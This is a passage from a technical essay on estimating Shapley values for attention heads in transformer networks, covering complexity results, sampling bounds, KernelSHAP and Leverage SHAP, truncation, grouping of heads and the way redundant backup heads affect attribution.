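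*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that computing exact Shapley values remains hard for highly simplified neural networks, even when missing features take fixed baseline values. The result also applies to components. A network can be given a first layer in which each component passes one input on unchanged. Replacing a component's output with the baseline then has the same effect as replacing its input, so a fast exact method that worked for components in every network would also work for features.

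The positive results apply less well to transformers, which have real-valued activations and are very wide. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, the time to compute exact SHAP values grows only polynomially if the network's width is fixed, but the problem remains hard if only its depth is fixed. Exact algorithms are more useful after a researcher has fitted decision trees to ablation results, because fast exact methods exist for trees.

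These proofs are about the worst case, and about exact answers. They leave room for estimates with a small absolute error.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest estimate averages each component's contributions over random orders. Each order of $n$ components takes about $n$ runs and provides one sample per component.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, shows how many orders are enough. Let $r$ be the difference between the largest and smallest possible contribution. Maleki and colleagues use the inequality to show that one component's error stays within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of orders is

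$$m\ \ge\ \frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up the chances of a larger error for each of the $n$ components to cover them all at once, which replaces $2/\delta$ with $2n/\delta$.

If the value lies between 0 and 1, a contribution can be anything from −1 to 1, so $r=2$. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound works out as follows (arithmetic):

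- GPT-2 small, 144 heads: about 6,930 orders, or a million runs. At the speed measured by Gong and colleagues, these take about 5.5 hours.
- Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 heads: about 8,500 orders, or 8.7 million runs, which take about 18 days.

The number of orders hardly depends on the size of the network. A larger network needs more runs mainly because each order is longer, and each run is also slower.

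Both times assume that every run covers all 48 prompts. Using one randomly drawn prompt per order gives the same guarantee for the average over prompts, as long as the value stays between 0 and 1 on every prompt. If a GPU can then process 48 differently ablated copies of the model's activations together, the calculated times fall to about 7 minutes and 9 hours.

The bound is also very loose. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the Shapley values of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters with a tolerance of 0.0001. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 billion orders (calculated here), but their ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. They used confidence intervals based on the measured variance, which is tiny when most contributions are close to zero.

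An error bound of 0.05 is large compared with the value of a typical head. If the values of 144 heads add up to 1, the average head gets 0.007. Ten interchangeable heads that together supply 0.4 would get 0.04 each, which is below the bound and so can't be reliably distinguished from zero. Cutting the error to 0.005 takes 100 times as many orders, or about 23 days for GPT-2 small and almost five years for Llama on the original assumptions.

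### Redundancy makes sampling harder

One sampled order gives the exact Shapley value of a head that adds the same amount to every coalition. Each of two interchangeable heads instead adds 1 in half of the orders and nothing in the rest, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.5, the largest possible for contributions between 0 and 1.

By the usual normal approximation, estimating one head's value to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about $384(m-1)$ sampled orders for a group of $m$ interchangeable heads. That works out to 384 orders for a pair and almost 3,500 for a group of ten. Maleki and colleagues warn that this approximation becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. It is least reliable when most samples are zero and a few are large, as they are for a big redundant group.

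They recommend stratified sampling, which groups contributions by coalition size and samples each group. For one of two interchangeable heads in a large network, this lowers the variance from 1/4 to about 1/6 (by arithmetic). Running each order forwards and backwards works better for a pair, because each head comes before its partner in exactly one of the two runs and so averages exactly 1/2. With three interchangeable heads, the average is 1/2 for the first and last of the three and zero for the middle one, so sampling error remains.

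### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits all the Shapley values together. It rests on an older result that they solve a weighted least-squares problem. Among all scores $x_i$ that add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the Shapley values minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}x_i-\big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)\big)\Big]^2.$$

For two interchangeable components, the constraint is $x_a+x_b=1$, and the coalitions $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ both have value 1. The best fit gives each component its Shapley value of 1/2, although it then predicts a value of 1/2 instead of 1 for either component alone.

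KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for them. Each run of the model then helps to estimate every component's score. When components are instead switched on one at a time in a random order, each run helps to estimate only the scores of the component just switched on and the next one.

KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 144 heads, about 60% of its samples have at most 14 heads on or at most 14 off (calculated from the weights). Leverage SHAP, introduced by Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead chooses a size between 1 and $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size, and corrects the weights in the fit. Musco and Witter prove an accuracy guarantee for a number of runs that grows roughly as $n\log n$.

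Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling, which adds the complement of every sampled coalition. This cut the error by a factor of about four or more. In tests on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library. With ten runs per feature, its average squared error was at most 1.4% of the squared length of the vector of true Shapley values.

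Shapley values are likely to be harder to estimate for redundant heads. Musco and Witter's error bound is proportional to a number $\gamma$, which measures how badly a sum of the Shapley values fits the values of the coalitions and is zero if components do not interact. If one redundant group supplies the whole output of a large network and the other components do nothing, $\gamma$ works out to about 1 for a group of two, 2.5 for three and 19 for ten. Error also increased with $\gamma$ in their experiments.

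Musco and Witter used decision trees with a maximum depth of four so that they would have exact values for comparison. No interaction in these trees could involve more than four features, so the tests included no large redundant groups such as ten interchangeable heads, which have a ten-way interaction.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the fit and proves that paired sampling already accounts for all pairwise interactions without extra computation, which is consistent with the example of running the order forwards and backwards. Adding three-way terms improves accuracy further, but the improvement is smaller with 60 or more players because the method can include only a few of the possible triples, and the heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 of them.

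### Comparison with gradients and co-ablation

The next table compares the methods. Gong and colleagues measured the times for single ablation and conditional co-ablation, and the other times are estimates based on the same speed per run.

| Method | Runs, GPT-2 small | Time | Runs, Llama 3.1 8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | not measured | 2 forward, 1 backward | not measured |
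| Single ablation | 145 | 2.9 s | 1,025 | 3 min |
| Conditional co-ablation | 290 | 5.7 s | 2,050 | 6 min |
| KernelSHAP, ten runs per head | 1,440 | 28 s | 10,240 | 30 min |
| All heads and pairs | 10,440 | 3.4 min | 524,800 | 26 h |
| Random orders, error 0.05 | 1 million | 5.5 h | 8.7 million | 18 days |

Attribution patching is the only method whose number of passes does not grow with the number of heads, but it assigns no credit to a dormant backup. Conditional co-ablation takes twice as many runs as single ablation and reveals backups if the researcher can name the primary heads. A researcher who has no suspected primary could scan all pairs, but this would still miss groups of three or more heads.

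The run count in the KernelSHAP row comes with no guarantee of accuracy. Ten runs per feature worked well on tabular data, but nobody appears to have tested whether ten is enough for attention heads with known backups.

### Stopping early

Ghorbani and Zou combined their bandit algorithm with truncation, which saves runs by recording a contribution of zero for the remaining components in an order once performance falls below a threshold.

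If switching a component on never lowers performance, the skipped contributions in one order add up to at most the threshold minus the value of the fully ablated network. This limit no longer applies when some components lower performance. In GPT-2 small, for example, the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit lower the logit difference by 1.08 once the circuit is off, and an order that stopped at that point would omit this effect.

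The sampler can also miss the contribution of large redundant groups. When heads are turned off in random order, the last of ten interchangeable heads is turned off 91% of the way through, on average (10/11), and the group's contribution appears only then. If losing other heads has already pushed performance below the threshold, the sampler records zero for the whole group, even if the group was still contributing a little.

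The choice of truncation threshold therefore matters. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which divides credit among the source documents of an AI-written summary rather than among model components, found that loose truncation made the estimates less accurate, while strict truncation behaved much like ordinary sampling.

### Merging components into fewer players

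Treating several components as one player also reduces the number of runs. If each of the 32 attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B is one player, the sampling bound falls to about 183,000 runs, or 9 hours (arithmetic).

Merging heads into one player also changes the scores, as it did with the hand-worked copies. The merged player gets full credit for any interaction among its own heads. Credit for an interaction between players is split equally among the players involved, regardless of how many heads each contains.

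If three primary heads and one backup can each supply the same 1 logit, merging the primaries into one player lowers their combined Shapley credit from 3/4 to 1/2.

Grouping by layer can also mix heads with opposite effects. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains name mover 10.0, negative name mover 10.7 and four of the eight documented backups. A score for the whole layer would add 10.7's negative contribution to the others' positive ones and hide any substitution among these heads. Grouping by function avoids this if the functions are known.

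### Networks with most of their heads missing

A more basic objection is that many coalitions leave too little of the network for its output to be meaningful. Inception-v3 stopped working with only about 10% of its filters missing. In a random order, every coalition size is equally common, so about nine coalitions in ten lack more than a tenth of the heads. Methods that switch each head on with probability 1/2 sample half-empty networks even more often. With 144 heads, about 95% of their samples have between 60 and 84 heads on (calculated).

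How much this matters depends on the value function. When it is accuracy, as in the image networks, Shapley values mainly reflect the few coalitions that still work. A logit difference can keep changing as more components are removed, long after the model has stopped doing the task. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference when at least 90% of the heads are on and 0.2 otherwise. Its Shapley value is $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$, and almost two-thirds of that comes from coalitions with fewer than 90% of the heads on, where the network may no longer do anything recognisable.

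Replacing components' outputs with their averages disrupts the network less than replacing them with zeros. Ghorbani and Zou chose averages because they preserve the mean signal that a layer passes on. But a component may never produce its average output on any real input, and replacing many outputs at once can still put the network in an unfamiliar state.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, so every replacement is one that the component really produces. If all the replacements come from the same prompt, and the input embeddings and every other component are players too, the first and last coalitions in each order are ordinary runs of the model. The coalitions in between mix outputs from two prompts. The scores measure only what differs between those prompts, and Aghilar and colleagues stress that the choice of replacement distribution defines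 what is being estimated.

One can also restrict the game to a known circuit and leave everything else on. With ten heads as players, the game is small enough to enumerate, and no coalition lacks more than 7% of GPT-2 small's heads. However, this can bring back the undercount that Shapley values were supposed to correct. In the two-component backup game, if $b$ is not a player and always stays on, the Shapley value of $a$ is $1-r$, which equals its single-ablation effect. Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head game has the same problem because all the documented backups stay on.

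Adding the backups solves this and takes little compute. The three name movers and eight backups form 2,048 coalitions, which would take about 40 seconds to evaluate at the speed Gong and colleagues measured. If a circuit's backups aren't documented, a researcher could first use conditional co-ablation to find candidates, then compute exact Shapley values for those heads and the primaries. Any backup missing from the list would still hide part of the primaries' effect.
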